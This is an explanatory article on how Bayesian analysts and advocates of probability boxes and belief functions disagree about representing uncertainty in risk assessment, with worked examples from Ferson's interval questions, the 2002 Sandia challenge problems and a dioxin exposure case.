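# Bayesian objections to probability boxes and belief functions in risk assessment

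## Probability boxes, belief functions and the Bayesian alternative

A risk assessment estimates how likely some harm is and how bad it could be. Bayesian analysts express all their uncertainty about the harm as probability, so their answer is a single number or a single distribution. Probability boxes and belief functions instead give lower and upper bounds on the probability of the harm. Engineers, environmental scientists and statisticians have argued since the 1990s over which kind of answer an assessment should give.

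The disagreement appears even in very small problems. *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson, 1996) describes a question that Ferson, a risk analyst at Applied Biomathematics, had posted to RISKANAL, an email list for people in the field. The question was what A times B is, given only that A is somewhere from 0.2 to 0.4 and B is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5.

About two thirds of the 55 people who replied multiplied the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together, and answered that the product lies in [0.06, 0.2]. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic approach. Most of their solutions used uniform distributions for A and B, which make every value in each range equally likely, followed by a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value of A and a value of B at random and multiplies them to build up a distribution of products.

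Both camps agree that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2, but the simulation also estimates how likely different values are within that range. If the draws are independent, about 70% of the products fall in the middle half of the range and only about 11% exceed 0.16. Ferson objected that nothing in the question supports this concentration in the centre. Two of the 55 respondents put a uniform distribution on the product itself, which makes the chance of exceeding 0.16 about 29%. Spreading probability evenly over the product instead of the inputs therefore raises this chance by a factor of more than two and a half. The interval answer avoids this discrepancy, but it leaves the chance of exceeding 0.16 anywhere between 0 and 1.

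### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the dispute is about whether ignorance is the same sort of thing as randomness. Aleatory uncertainty is variation that would remain even if someone fully understood the process, such as the difference between one year's floods and the next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and could shrink as people learn more. A person about to toss a bent coin faces both. A few thousand tosses would reveal the coin's bias, but the result of the next toss would still be uncertain.

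People have used probability for both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty since the late 1600s, according to two engineers quoted in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), a machine learning paper. The paper adds that machine learning took the two terms from the engineering literature. In *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, a manual for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) treat the two kinds of uncertainty as fundamentally distinct and want a representation that keeps them separate.

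In the mailing-list question, the range for A could mean that A is one fixed number that nobody has measured well, or that A varies from case to case. Ferson conceded that a uniform distribution may be a reasonable way to represent a poorly measured fixed number. But if A varies, high values might occur far more often than the uniform distribution implies, and an analyst who uses it to certify that something is safe could understate the danger.

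### Subjective probability, priors and updating

A subjective probability is a single number that expresses a person's degree of belief and obeys the probability axioms. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, a certain event has probability 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. On this view, probability always describes somebody's state of information. Most spectators at a race may give a horse a low chance of winning while the person who fixed the race gives it a very different one, and neither is mistaken. Subjective probability therefore already covers ignorance, and an analyst needs no separate tool for it.

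A degree of belief is traditionally interpreted as a betting rate, which Rabinowicz and Eriksson define precisely. Suppose a bet costs C and pays a prize S if an event happens. The bet is fair for a person who would willingly take either side of it, and the ratio C/S is that person's degree of belief in the event. For example, someone who would either buy or sell, for $5, a ticket that pays $10 if a coin lands heads has a degree of belief of 0.5 in heads.

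People do not always have one such price. Troffaes (2024), in *Fundamentally finitary foundations for probability and bounded probability*, imagines a ticket that pays $10 if it snows in Moscow tomorrow. A person might buy it at any price below $3, sell it at any price above $9, and be undecided in between. A strict Bayesian would press for a single price. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave the theory of bounds its standard form, held that the gap is not irrational. On Walley's account, this person has a lower probability of 0.3 for snow and an upper probability of 0.9.

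Betting rates also fail to measure belief about catastrophes. Suppose two people agree that the world has a one in two chance of ending next week. Neither would pay anything for a ticket that pays $10 if it does, so the betting rate is zero while the belief is 0.5. The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley offered a different interpretation of probability for such cases. The person describes an urn of coloured balls and declares that the event is exactly as uncertain as drawing a particular colour at random. In this example, half the balls would have that colour. Troffaes shows that the urn also works for bounds, because a person who cannot specify the colour of every ball can still commit to a minimum share of one colour. Neither side therefore needs betting to interpret its probabilities or bounds.

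Bayesians also need a starting point. A prior is the probability distribution they assign to an unknown before seeing the data. When evidence E arrives, they update by conditionalisation, which replaces the old probability of X with

p(X given E) = p(X and E) / p(E).

Suppose an engineer gives a batch of valves a 20% chance of being faulty. Valves from a faulty batch fail a test 10% of the time, and valves from a sound batch fail it 1% of the time. One valve fails. The probability of a faulty batch and a failed test is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the probability of a sound batch and a failed test is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, so the chance that the batch is faulty rises to 0.02/0.028, or about 71%. A colleague who started from 50% would reach about 91% after the same failure.

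Ferson disliked this dependence on the person. Ferson acknowledged that most probability theorists had adopted the subjective view, but thought a public health regulator should not mix an analyst's beliefs with measurements. On this account, the result would be a "formal calculation of suspicions" rather than an estimate of how often people are harmed.

### Probability boxes

For an uncertain quantity X, the cumulative distribution function F(x) is the probability that X is no larger than x. It climbs from 0 to 1 as x increases. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of such functions, a lower one L and an upper one U, with

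L(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ U(x) for every x.

A probability box (p-box) represents every cumulative distribution function F that lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. If L and U coincide, the p-box is an ordinary probability distribution. If the analyst knows only a range, U jumps from 0 to 1 at the bottom of the range and L does so at the top. The slope of the bounds reflects aleatory variation, and the gap between them reflects epistemic uncertainty.

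Ferson's second problem mixes the two. A now lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and nothing more is known about it. B varies from case to case and has a known lognormal distribution (a skewed curve with no negative values), with a median of 5 and a standard deviation equal to a fifth of its mean. Since B is always positive, the product always lies between 0.2 × B and 0.3 × B. The distribution of 0.2 × B is therefore the upper bound U, and the distribution of 0.3 × B is the lower bound L.

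An analyst can read this p-box upwards from a value to bound a probability, or across from a probability to bound a percentile. The probability that the product is no larger than 1 lies between about 2% and 50%, and its 95th percentile lies between about 1.4 and 2.1. With a uniform distribution on A instead, Ferson's simulation gave about a 15% chance of a product below 1. Probability bounds analysis is the set of methods for adding, multiplying and otherwise calculating with p-boxes.

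Regulators often work with a risk limit, a stated probability or expected loss that an activity must not exceed. Suppose the product in this example is a dose, and the rule is that no more than 5% of doses may be above 2. The p-box puts the share above 2 between 0.02% and 7.3%. Because 5% lies inside this interval, the p-box does not settle whether the activity meets the limit. If the upper bound were below 5%, the activity would meet the limit under every distribution in the box, and if the lower bound were above 5%, it would break the limit under every one.

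A Bayesian with a uniform distribution on A gets about 1.8%, well under the limit. That figure averages over the ignorance about A, but a Bayesian can also keep variation and ignorance apart, as the p-box does. If A is a single unknown constant, the same uniform distribution implies a chance of about 11% that the true share of doses above 2 is more than 5%. The two analyses differ in that both Bayesian figures depend on the uniform distribution on A, an assumption the p-box does not require.

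### Belief functions

Belief functions start from evidence that points to a set of possibilities without distinguishing among them. The analyst divides a total of 1 into portions of probability mass and gives each portion to a set of outcomes. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which every portion goes to a single outcome. For an event E, with m(S) as the mass on a set S,

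- belief: Bel(E) = the sum of m(S) over all sets S that lie inside E
- plausibility: Pl(E) = the sum of m(S) over all sets S that overlap E.

The belief in an event E is the total weight of the evidence that guarantees E, and its plausibility is the total weight of the evidence compatible with E. Plausibility always equals 1 minus the belief in "not E".

An urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg used as an example in 1961 shows the arithmetic. It holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. This composition justifies a mass of 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {blue, yellow}, but no particular division of the 2/3 between blue and yellow.

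| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The two numbers differ only where the evidence is incomplete. A Bayesian who sees no reason to favour blue over yellow would give each a probability of 1/3, the same as red. The belief function distinguishes a probability based on counting marbles from one based on ignorance.

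### How the representations relate

Probability boxes and belief functions are both special cases of a credal set, a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. The lower probability of an event is the smallest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. When evidence arrives, every member updates by conditionalisation. Suppose the members' priors that a batch of valves is faulty run from 10% to 50%, and a failed test is ten times as likely if the batch is faulty as if it is not. After one failed test, their probabilities run from 53% to 91%.

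The committee's lower and upper probabilities leave out some of what it knows. In Ellsberg's urn, the members' probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3, as do their probabilities for yellow, but each member's two probabilities add up to exactly 2/3. The two intervals alone don't show that this sum is fixed.

*Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki, 2008) relates p-boxes and belief functions through credal sets. Every belief function determines a credal set, which contains all the probability distributions that give each event at least its belief. Every p-box also determines a credal set, and some belief function always determines the same one. However, some belief functions determine credal sets that no p-box does.

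Converting a belief function into a p-box can lose information, as an example from Ferson and colleagues shows. Suppose half the readings from a crude water gauge are "between 1 and 3 metres" and the other half are "between 2 and 4 metres", so each interval gets a mass of 0.5. The p-box's upper bound, U(x), is the plausibility that the level is no higher than x, and its lower bound, L(x), is the belief. The upper bound steps up at 1 and 2 metres, where the intervals begin, and the lower bound steps up at 3 and 4 metres, where they end. A second gauge, with half its readings "between 1 and 4 metres" and half "between 2 and 3 metres", gives the same p-box because its intervals begin and end at the same four points.

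Both gauges give a probability of 0 to 0.5 that the water is above 3 metres. For the probability that it is between 2 and 3 metres, the first gauge's crossed readings give 0 to 1, while the second gauge gives 0.5 to 1 because half of its readings guarantee it. Each belief structure on the real line thus yields one p-box, but a single p-box matches many structures. Destercke and colleagues conclude that p-boxes are enough for checking only whether a quantity crosses a threshold, but are much less adequate for checking whether it stays close to a target. Most risk limits are thresholds, so this loss of information is often harmless in risk assessment.

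P-boxes and belief functions also give largely the same results in calculations. Regan, Ferson and Berleant compared four methods of propagating bounds through addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in *Equivalence of methods for uncertainty propagation of real-valued random variables*. One of the methods was based on belief functions. All four gave the same results for cumulative distributions of positive quantities, provided the belief functions assigned their mass to closed intervals. An objection to the width of a p-box in such a calculation therefore also applies to belief functions.

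The interpretations match less closely. Glenn Shafer, who gave belief functions their modern form, interpreted Bel(E) as the degree to which the evidence supports E, not as a lower bound on a hidden probability. An argument that assumes a true distribution between the bounds may therefore not apply at all to Shafer's interpretation. It may not apply to Walley's either, because he did not think that imprecise probabilities require an underlying distribution to exist.

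### Where the methods came from

Bounds on probability are older than the modern Bayesian movement. In 1854 George Boole doubted that the strength of an expectation could always be given a number, and Ferson and colleagues mention suggestions that interval probabilities go back to his work of that year. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ranked. In 1935 Maurice Fréchet published limits on the probability of combined events when nothing is assumed about their dependence. The statistician I. J. Good did not oppose subjective probability, but he thought that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval of values. He often used precise figures anyway because they were simpler.

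Arthur Dempster worked out lower and upper probabilities from set-valued evidence in 1967, and Shafer developed them into a theory of evidence in 1976. That theory includes Dempster's rule for combining independent sources, which has been controversial ever since. Robert Williamson and Tom Downs published practical algorithms for arithmetic on bounded distributions in 1990. Ferson and collaborators then applied these ideas to environmental and engineering risk assessment under the name p-boxes.

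A workshop in Albuquerque in August 2002 brought the two sides together to discuss a set of challenge problems about uncertain expert knowledge. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) responded with the strong Bayesian position that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. They also argued that the information in the problems was unlike anything a real expert would supply. They thought an expert would rarely know that A lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and nothing else about it. Ferson had anticipated this kind of objection in 1996, replying that some such ignorance remains in virtually every real problem, even when the analyst knows more than a range.

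Official bodies have not had to choose a single method. Writing for the European Food Safety Authority, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, prefer subjective probability and describe uncertainty as personal to the assessors. They still include probability bounds analysis among their methods, for cases where assessors can state only part of a distribution and for checking how cautious a "conservative" assumption is. They also hold that assessors should describe the uncertainty and decision-makers should decide what to do about it. On this view, an assessor in the dose example above can legitimately report an interval that includes values above and below the limit, and leave decision-makers to act on it.

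Bayesian critics raise three objections to reporting bounds on probabilities. They say that bounds give no coherent guide to decisions, that they grow too wide to be useful when a calculation repeats a variable or the dependence between variables is unknown, and that an analyst who reports them has only postponed the choice of a prior.

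## Repeated variables in a Sandia algebra problem

Bounds can grow too wide when the same unknown appears twice in a formula. Sandia National Laboratories set such a formula for a workshop it held in Albuquerque on 6 and 7 August 2002. In *The Method of Belief Scales as a Means for Dealing with Uncertainty*, Pilch (2005) explains that the laboratory was increasingly using simulation in its weapons work, often with sparse information about the inputs. The workshop used simple challenge problems to compare ways of carrying that uncertainty through a model.

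*Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop* (Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues, 2004) lists four difficulties that the organisers built in: epistemic uncertainty, its combination with aleatory uncertainty, the merging of several sources, and models with repeated parameters. Participants brought about a dozen methods, including ordinary probability theory, p-boxes and belief functions.

The first problem asks about

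y = (a + b)^a.

In the simplest version of the problem, a lies in [0.1, 1] and b lies in [0, 1]. The problem gives no other information about either.

### Two ranges for one formula

The simplest interval method evaluates a formula one operation at a time and keeps only the lowest and highest possible values at each step. Here, a + b is at least 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 and at most 1 + 1 = 2. The next step raises a number from [0.1, 2] to a power from [0.1, 1]. The smallest result is 0.1^1 = 0.1 and the largest is 2^1 = 2, so the answer is [0.1, 2].

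However, y can never be as low as 0.1, because a would have to be 0.1 inside the bracket and 1 in the exponent at the same time. This false widening of the interval is the repeated-variable problem. *Neural network model for imprecise regression with interval dependent variables* (2022) gives a simpler example, in which x lies in [1, 2] and the same method gives [−1, 1] for x − x, even though x − x is always zero.

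For any fixed a, y rises with b because the exponent is positive, so the smallest y comes at b = 0, where y = a^a. The logarithm of a^a is a ln a, whose slope, ln a + 1, is zero at a = 1/e, or about 0.368. There y is 0.692, while at the two ends of a's range a^a is higher, at 0.794 and 1. The largest y comes when a and b are both 1, so the true range of y is [0.692, 2].

The first range is 45% wider than the true range, and all the excess is at the low end. If a device fails whenever y drops below 0.5, the first range allows any probability of failure from 0 to 1, while the true range rules failure out. If the device instead fails whenever y exceeds 1.5, the extra width makes no difference.

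Calculations with p-boxes can have the same fault. Ferson and Hajagos (2004), in *Arithmetic with uncertain numbers*, cut each input's p-box into intervals, each with its own probability. They calculate with every combination of intervals and reassemble the results into a new p-box. Each of these calculations uses interval arithmetic, so a repeated variable can make all the resulting intervals too wide.

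### Why Monte Carlo sampling avoids the error

A Monte Carlo simulation of this problem draws one value of a and one value of b, then calculates y from that pair. If it draws a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, it calculates 0.7^0.4, or about 0.87. Each draw uses the same a in the bracket and the exponent, so it cannot combine a low a in the bracket with a high a in the exponent. The simulation therefore never produces a value below 0.692.

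The range of sampled values errs in the opposite direction because it can miss possible extremes. With uniform distributions on a and b, about one draw in 400 gives a y above 1.9, so a simulation with 100 draws has only about a one in five chance of including such a value. Pilch describes 50 to 100 runs as a challenging but achievable target for many of Sandia's weapons simulations.

A Bayesian would normally report probabilities rather than treat the highest sampled value as a maximum. But those probabilities depend on distributions that the problem does not supply, as in Ferson's mailing-list question.

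Sampling avoids the repeated-variable problem because it evaluates the whole formula at once. A calculation with precise probabilities can still go wrong if it proceeds one operation at a time. In the doctoral thesis *Probabilistic Arithmetic*, Williamson set out to replace arithmetic on numbers with arithmetic on random variables, using convolution, a standard way of finding the distribution of a sum. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that X + X exceeds 1.8 is 10%, because this happens when X exceeds 0.9. A program that convolves the two appearances of X as if they were independent gets 2%. This error makes the danger look five times smaller, whereas the error in interval arithmetic can only widen the result. Gray, De Angelis and Ferson (2021), in *Towards Puffin*, suggest that repeated variables cause trouble in many, if not all, methods of calculating with uncertainty.

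### Remedies and their costs

The cleanest remedy is to rewrite the formula so that each unknown appears once. Gray and colleagues take a in [1, 2], b in [−1, 1] and c in [3, 4]. Calculating ab + ac gives [1, 10], but the equivalent a(b + c) gives [2, 10]. *Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase* (2022) proves that interval arithmetic gives the exact range when no variable repeats, provided the inputs can take any combination of values in their ranges.

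Many formulas can't easily be rewritten like this. There is no obvious way to write (a + b)^a with a single a, and polynomials are generally hard to rearrange. Sometimes removing one repetition creates another. In the formula for the distance an accelerating object travels, s = ut + ½at², time t appears twice. Gray and colleagues rewrite it so that t appears once, but then the speed u and the acceleration a both repeat, and the new formula divides by a, which fails if a could be zero. When both versions work, an analyst can calculate both ranges and keep their overlap, since each contains the true range.

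Repetitions can also be hard to see in long programs. If one line defines c = a + b and a later line divides c by 1 − ab, a and b each appear twice in the full calculation but only once in each line. Gray and colleagues built a prototype compiler, Puffin, that rewrites programs so that they calculate with uncertain quantities. They propose that it detect such repetitions and insert better formulas, although tracking every dependency uses extra memory and the programmer's intentions are not always clear from the code.

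Another remedy is to split the repeated variable's interval into pieces, calculate a range for each piece and combine the results. In the workshop problem, for a piece running from l to u, the lowest possible base is l and the highest exponent is u, so the lower bound for that piece is l^u. The smallest of these is the lower bound for the whole problem. With equal pieces, it approaches the true minimum of 0.6922 from below:

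| Number of pieces | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 |
| 9 | 0.617 |
| 90 | 0.685 |
| 900 | 0.6915 |

Splitting one variable in a short formula takes little computation, but splitting ten repeated variables into nine pieces each takes about 3.5 billion calculations. Even splitting a single variable into 90 pieces would use most of the computing budget that Pilch describes, and the analyst would first have to make the simulation code accept intervals.

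Other methods use the shape of the function. A mean-value form takes the function's value at the middle of the interval, then uses bounds on the slope to limit how far the function could rise or fall on either side. For x − x, the middle value and the slope are both zero, so the answer is exactly zero. For a^a over the whole range [0.1, 1], however, it gives a lower bound of about 0.13, which barely improves on 0.1. The method works well only on narrow intervals, so the range still has to be split, which takes extra computation.

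An automated logic solver can also rule out impossible combinations of intervals. *Rigorous Roundoff Error Analysis of Probabilistic Floating-Point Computations* (2021) starts with no assumption about how two quantities depend on each other, which gives a very wide p-box. It then uses the solver to find the combinations that cannot occur and gives them zero probability. In the workshop problem, this check would eliminate combinations that pair a low value of *a* in the bracket with a high value of *a* in the exponent.

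Optimisation is the most direct remedy, since it searches the permitted values of a and b for the smallest and largest y. The calculation with a^a above is an example done by hand. Larger models need a computer search, which may stop at a local peak or miss a narrow one. Finding the exact range is NP-hard even for quadratic formulas, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the number of inputs grows. Kreinovich and Ferson, in *Computing Best-Possible Bounds for the Distribution of a Sum of Several Variables*, prove a similar result for sums whose terms have an unknown dependence.

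Some problems have a structure that makes them easier. *Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase* gives a polynomial-time method for one widely used calculation, the discrete Fourier transform of interval data. Sandia has also continued to work on the amount of computation required. In *Efficient Algorithms for Mixed Aleatory-Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Radiation-Hardened Electronics*, Eldred and Swiler (2009) combine a search over the epistemic inputs with a compact approximation of the effect of random variation, and report better accuracy and efficiency than earlier methods.

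### Guaranteed bounds and tight bounds

Bounds are guaranteed if no possible value lies outside them, and tight if they are also as narrow as possible. The range [0.1, 2] is guaranteed but not tight, while [0.692, 2] is both. The lowest and highest values in a Monte Carlo sample usually fall inside the true range, so they are not guaranteed bounds.

The workshop's second problem illustrates how an analyst can lose the guarantee while trying to tighten the bounds. A machine shakes a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with damping c and frequency ω. The problem asks how much the system magnifies the motion:

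D = k / √((k − mω²)² + (cω)²).

Both k and ω appear more than once. In *Computing with Epistemic Uncertainty*, a technical note for Australia's defence research agency, Warren (2015) reduces the inputs to the intervals [10, 12] for m, [60, 230] for k, [5, 25] for c and [2, 3.5] for ω. Warren gets [0.29, 2.63] using interval arithmetic and narrows this to [0.49, 2.63] with a numerical search.

The upper limit is wrong. If k = 147, m = 12, c = 5 and ω = 3.5, then k − mω² is zero and D is 147/17.5, or 8.4. The mistake arose because k − mω² ranges from −87 to 190 and Warren squared only the two end points, which leaves out zero. Warren then looked for the maximum only among values up to the resulting limit of 2.63. Correct interval arithmetic gives about [0.29, 23], and the true range is about [0.49, 8.46]. Warren's own comparison includes a maximum of about 8 from Ferson and Hajagos.

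The true maximum occurs at resonance, with k inside its range, not at an endpoint. Pilch warns about this because engineers often look for the worst case by setting every input to an extreme. In this problem, careless interval arithmetic can overstate the maximum almost threefold. A mistaken attempt at precision understated it by more than a factor of three, and only this second kind of error could lead an engineer to approve a machine that fails from vibration.

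The repeated-variable objection thus applies more to the calculation than to the representation. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) defines a p-box by the sharpest bounds that the available information implies. In the algebra problem, the information about a and b implies [0.692, 2], and the extra width comes entirely from treating the two appearances of a as different numbers. The workshop answers and later results that Warren collected all give [0.69, 2] for this version. Unknown dependence between different variables is a separate problem because the analyst actually lacks information.

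Still, the objection matters in practice for large models. An analyst may lack the computing power to find tight bounds and have to choose between guaranteed bounds that are too wide and narrower ones without a guarantee. This choice does not arise in the same form with Monte Carlo sampling, because the sampling error in an estimated probability depends on that probability and the number of runs, not on the number of inputs. Bayesians get this advantage by assigning a joint distribution to the inputs, so it is most valuable when they have evidence for that distribution.

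### What experts can supply

O'Hagan and Oakley rejected the problems for a more basic reason than the width of the answers. They argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. If so, an expert's vague statement is an imprecise report of a probability. The imprecision then comes from elicitation, the process of asking experts for their judgements and turning the answers into distributions, and not from a different kind of uncertainty.

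Some versions of the algebra problem support the complaint that the challenge problems are unrealistic. In one, three sources place a in [0.8, 1], [0.5, 0.7] and [0.1, 0.4] respectively. These ranges do not overlap, so at least two of the sources are certain of something false. In practice an analyst would ask them why they disagree, but the problem gives no reasons. Even Pilch, who criticises Bayesian methods, objects that the problems leave out the evidence behind the numbers.

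In *The anatomy of the squizzel*, Cooke (2004) counts more than 10,000 elicitations at Delft University of Technology or with its collaborators, on subjects from crane accidents to volcanic eruptions, and says that none involved the "bizarre situations" in the challenge problems. Cooke says experts had no trouble stating quantiles, such as a value they thought a quantity had a 5% chance of falling below. When experts are reported to be unable to give distributions, Cooke blames the analysts who interview them.

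This is good evidence that experts can answer probabilistic questions, and the Delft studies also scored the answers against quantities with known values. It is weaker evidence that experts hold precise beliefs before anyone asks. Cooke observes that experts generally cooperate and try to fit whatever format the analyst suggests. An expert who gives a 5% quantile on request might have given an interval just as readily.

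Cooke also asks what the alternatives to probability mean in terms of ordinary statements or choices. Cooke aims this question mainly at fuzzy sets and possibility theory, which grade how far something belongs to a category or how possible it is. It has less force against lower and upper probabilities, which Walley connected to the prices at which a person would buy or sell a bet.

Most workshop participants did not go as far as O'Hagan and Oakley. Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues report that some thought probability was enough for every kind of uncertainty, but that most considered the issues behind the problems legitimate and significant.

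### A Bayesian model of imprecise statements

O'Hagan and Oakley nevertheless tackled some of the problems as set, using a Bayesian method that measures the imprecision in experts' statements. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) describe such a method more fully. They start from the fact that an expert usually makes only a few statements, which many distributions would fit. Analysts normally choose a convenient family of distributions and find the member that fits best, ignoring the other distributions that would fit.

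That choice can matter a great deal for rare events. Suppose an engineer says that the wear on a bearing is as likely to be above 3 mm as below it, and has a 25% chance of exceeding 3.5 mm. A normal distribution that matches both statements gives a 0.35% chance of wear above 5 mm. A matching logistic distribution, which has slightly heavier tails, gives 1.2%, and a matching Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, gives 7.8%.

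Oakley and O'Hagan treat the engineer's whole distribution as an unknown curve. The analyst begins with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that can favour smooth ones. Conditioning on the engineer's statements then gives more weight to the curves that agree with them. The result is a probability distribution over the many curves that remain, and therefore over the probability the engineer assigns to more than 5 mm of wear. If "25%" was only a rough figure, the analyst can treat it as an imprecise reading of the engineer's actual probability, which spreads the resulting distribution further.

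This Bayesian method answers the complaint that Bayesians must hide imprecision behind a single curve. A p-box based on the same two statements puts the chance of more than 5 mm anywhere between 0 and 25%. The Bayesian method shows which parts of that interval are more plausible, but only because the analyst has assumed something about the shape of the curve. The method also assumes that the engineer has a precise probability for the analyst to discover. Walley's account allows that no such probability exists, and if he is right, better questioning would not settle the matter.

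### Data that arrive as intervals

The claim that experts rarely supply bare intervals does not apply to measurements, which are often intervals. A digital display that reads 12.4 indicates a value between 12.35 and 12.45. An inspector who finds a part intact in March and broken in June knows only that it broke between the two visits. A laboratory that does not detect a pollutant can report only that its concentration lies between zero and the detection limit. That limit is a property of the equipment, whereas an expert's interval may be somewhat arbitrary.

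Suppose a laboratory can detect a pollutant only at 2 micrograms per litre or more, and finds it in 40 of 100 water samples. The share of samples above 1 microgram per litre is then at least 40% and could be 100%. Many analysts replace each missing value with half the detection limit, although most theorists advise against it. Here that would put the other 60 samples at exactly 1 microgram per litre, so the calculated share above that level would be 40%, the lowest figure consistent with the data.

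For each undetected sample, Bayesians can use the probability that the concentration falls between 0 and 2 micrograms and update their distribution in the usual way, which is better than having an expert invent an exact value. But to estimate how many of those samples are above 1 microgram, they still need to assume how concentrations are distributed below the limit. Taking 10,000 more samples with the same equipment would make the 40% more reliable as an estimate for the whole river, but it would not show what share of the undetected concentrations are above 1 microgram.

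## Unknown dependence in a dioxin exposure assessment

A better calculation can remove the extra width that comes from repeated variables, but if an analyst does not know how two inputs are related, only more information can narrow the bounds. *Rough but ready tools for calculations under variability and uncertainty* (Ferson, 2007) gives an example from a Superfund site in California, one of the polluted places the US government has listed for clean-up. The assessment concerns adults living nearby who breathe in windborne soil contaminated with dioxin. Ferson adapted the inputs from a 1994 study by Copeland and colleagues.

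| Input | Value or distribution |
|---|---|
| Breathing rate | normal, mean 20 m³ a day, standard deviation 2 |
| Concentration in air | 2 mg/m³ |
| Fraction of particles retained in the lung | uniform from 0.46 to 1 |
| Fraction of the year exposed | uniform from 0.58 to 1 |
| Years exposed | exponential, mean 11 |
| Body weight | normal, mean 64.2 kg, standard deviation 13.19 |
| Averaging time | Gumbel (a skewed curve), location 70 years, scale 8 |

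The daily dose is the product of the first five inputs, divided by body weight and by the averaging time, which is roughly a lifetime. The concentration is far above any real level of dioxin in air, probably because the unit is wrong, but this does not affect the comparison that follows.

Each input has a precise value or distribution and appears only once in the formula. The only missing information is how the inputs are related. Ferson plots the dose first with all the inputs independent, then with no assumption about their dependence. If they are independent, the 95th percentile of the dose is just under 0.2 mg per kg of body weight per day. With no assumption, it lies somewhere between about 0.02 and 1. If a regulator required 95% of people to receive less than 0.5, the site would meet the limit under independence, but without that assumption it might or might not.

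### Fréchet bounds

The bounds rest on Fréchet's limits for combined events. Let event A have probability a and event B have probability b. Both can happen only on occasions when A happens, and only on occasions when B happens, so the probability of "A and B" cannot exceed the smaller of a and b. For the lower limit, adding a and b counts the overlap twice, so P(A or B) = a + b − P(A and B). This total cannot exceed 1, so the overlap must be at least a + b − 1. Therefore

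max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

The same equation gives the limits for "or". The probability is highest when the overlap is as small as possible and lowest when one event lies entirely inside the other:

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

These limits cannot be narrower without information about dependence, because each limit is reached under some relationship between A and B (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004, *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*).

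Suppose the probability of a fuel leak is between 0.2 and 0.25, the probability of a spark is between 0.1 and 0.3, and an explosion needs both. If the leak and the spark are independent, the probability of an explosion is between 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. With no assumption about their dependence, it is between 0 and 0.25. It could be as high as 0.25 if, for example, every leak short-circuits something and causes a spark.

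The upper limit for "or" explains the highest figure in the dioxin assessment. About 2.9% of people are exposed for more than 39 years, 1.6% weigh less than 36 kg, 0.1% breathe more than 26 m³ a day and 0.3% have an averaging time below 56 years. Together these groups include at most about 5% of people, regardless of how they overlap. Anyone outside all four groups has a dose of at most about 1, even if they retain every particle and are exposed all year. The 95th percentile therefore cannot be much above 1.

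### Three safeguards

Dependence matters most when safety relies on several things not failing together. Suppose a plant has three safeguards, each with a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.05, and an accident happens only if all three fail. If they are independent, the probability of an accident is between 0.01³ = 0.000001 and 0.05³ = 0.000125. With no assumption about dependence, it is between 0 and 0.05, since joint failure cannot be more likely than the failure of any one safeguard. This upper limit, called the Fréchet limit, is 400 times higher than the upper limit under independence. A fourth safeguard of the same quality would divide the independent upper limit by 20 but leave the Fréchet limit at 0.05.

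If a single failure were enough to cause an accident, dependence would matter much less. The probability would be between about 0.03 and 0.143 if the failures were independent, and between 0.01 and 0.15 with no assumption about dependence.

Many real systems combine both arrangements. Ferson and colleagues analyse a tank that could burst while a pump fills it. It bursts if the tank is defective, if a particular relay fails, or if a pressure switch fails together with any of three other control parts. Assuming independence gives a probability of about 3.5 in 100,000 each time the system is used, while making no assumption about dependence gives a range of 3 to 14 in 100,000. The upper limit is only four times the independent figure because the tank and the relay can each cause a burst alone, and they account for almost all of that figure. Joint failures of the pressure switch and another part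 contribute less than 0.002 in 100,000 under independence, but could contribute as much as 10 in 100,000 without that assumption.

### How plausible are the extreme cases?

A Bayesian can object that nobody believes the extreme cases. The probability that all three safeguards fail reaches the limit of 0.05 only if each has the highest permitted failure probability and they all fail on the same occasions. An engineer who built them to work on different principles would think this very unlikely. In the dioxin assessment, the people who receive the highest doses are light but breathe a lot, or have short lives but long exposures. But heavier people tend to breathe more, which makes very high doses less common. Bounds calculated without any assumption about dependence leave out this knowledge.

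Ferson replies that analysts who find the bounds too wide should add whatever information is missing, and that if they have none, narrower bounds would mislead their readers. Williamson had made a similar point in his thesis. He accepted that such bounds can quickly become loose, but thought this showed the danger of assuming independence just to get a single answer.

This reply works when the missing information rules something out. Often, though, engineers think a pattern of failures is unlikely but cannot rule it out. A Bayesian can express this judgement by giving the pattern a low probability, whereas Fréchet bounds can only include or exclude it.

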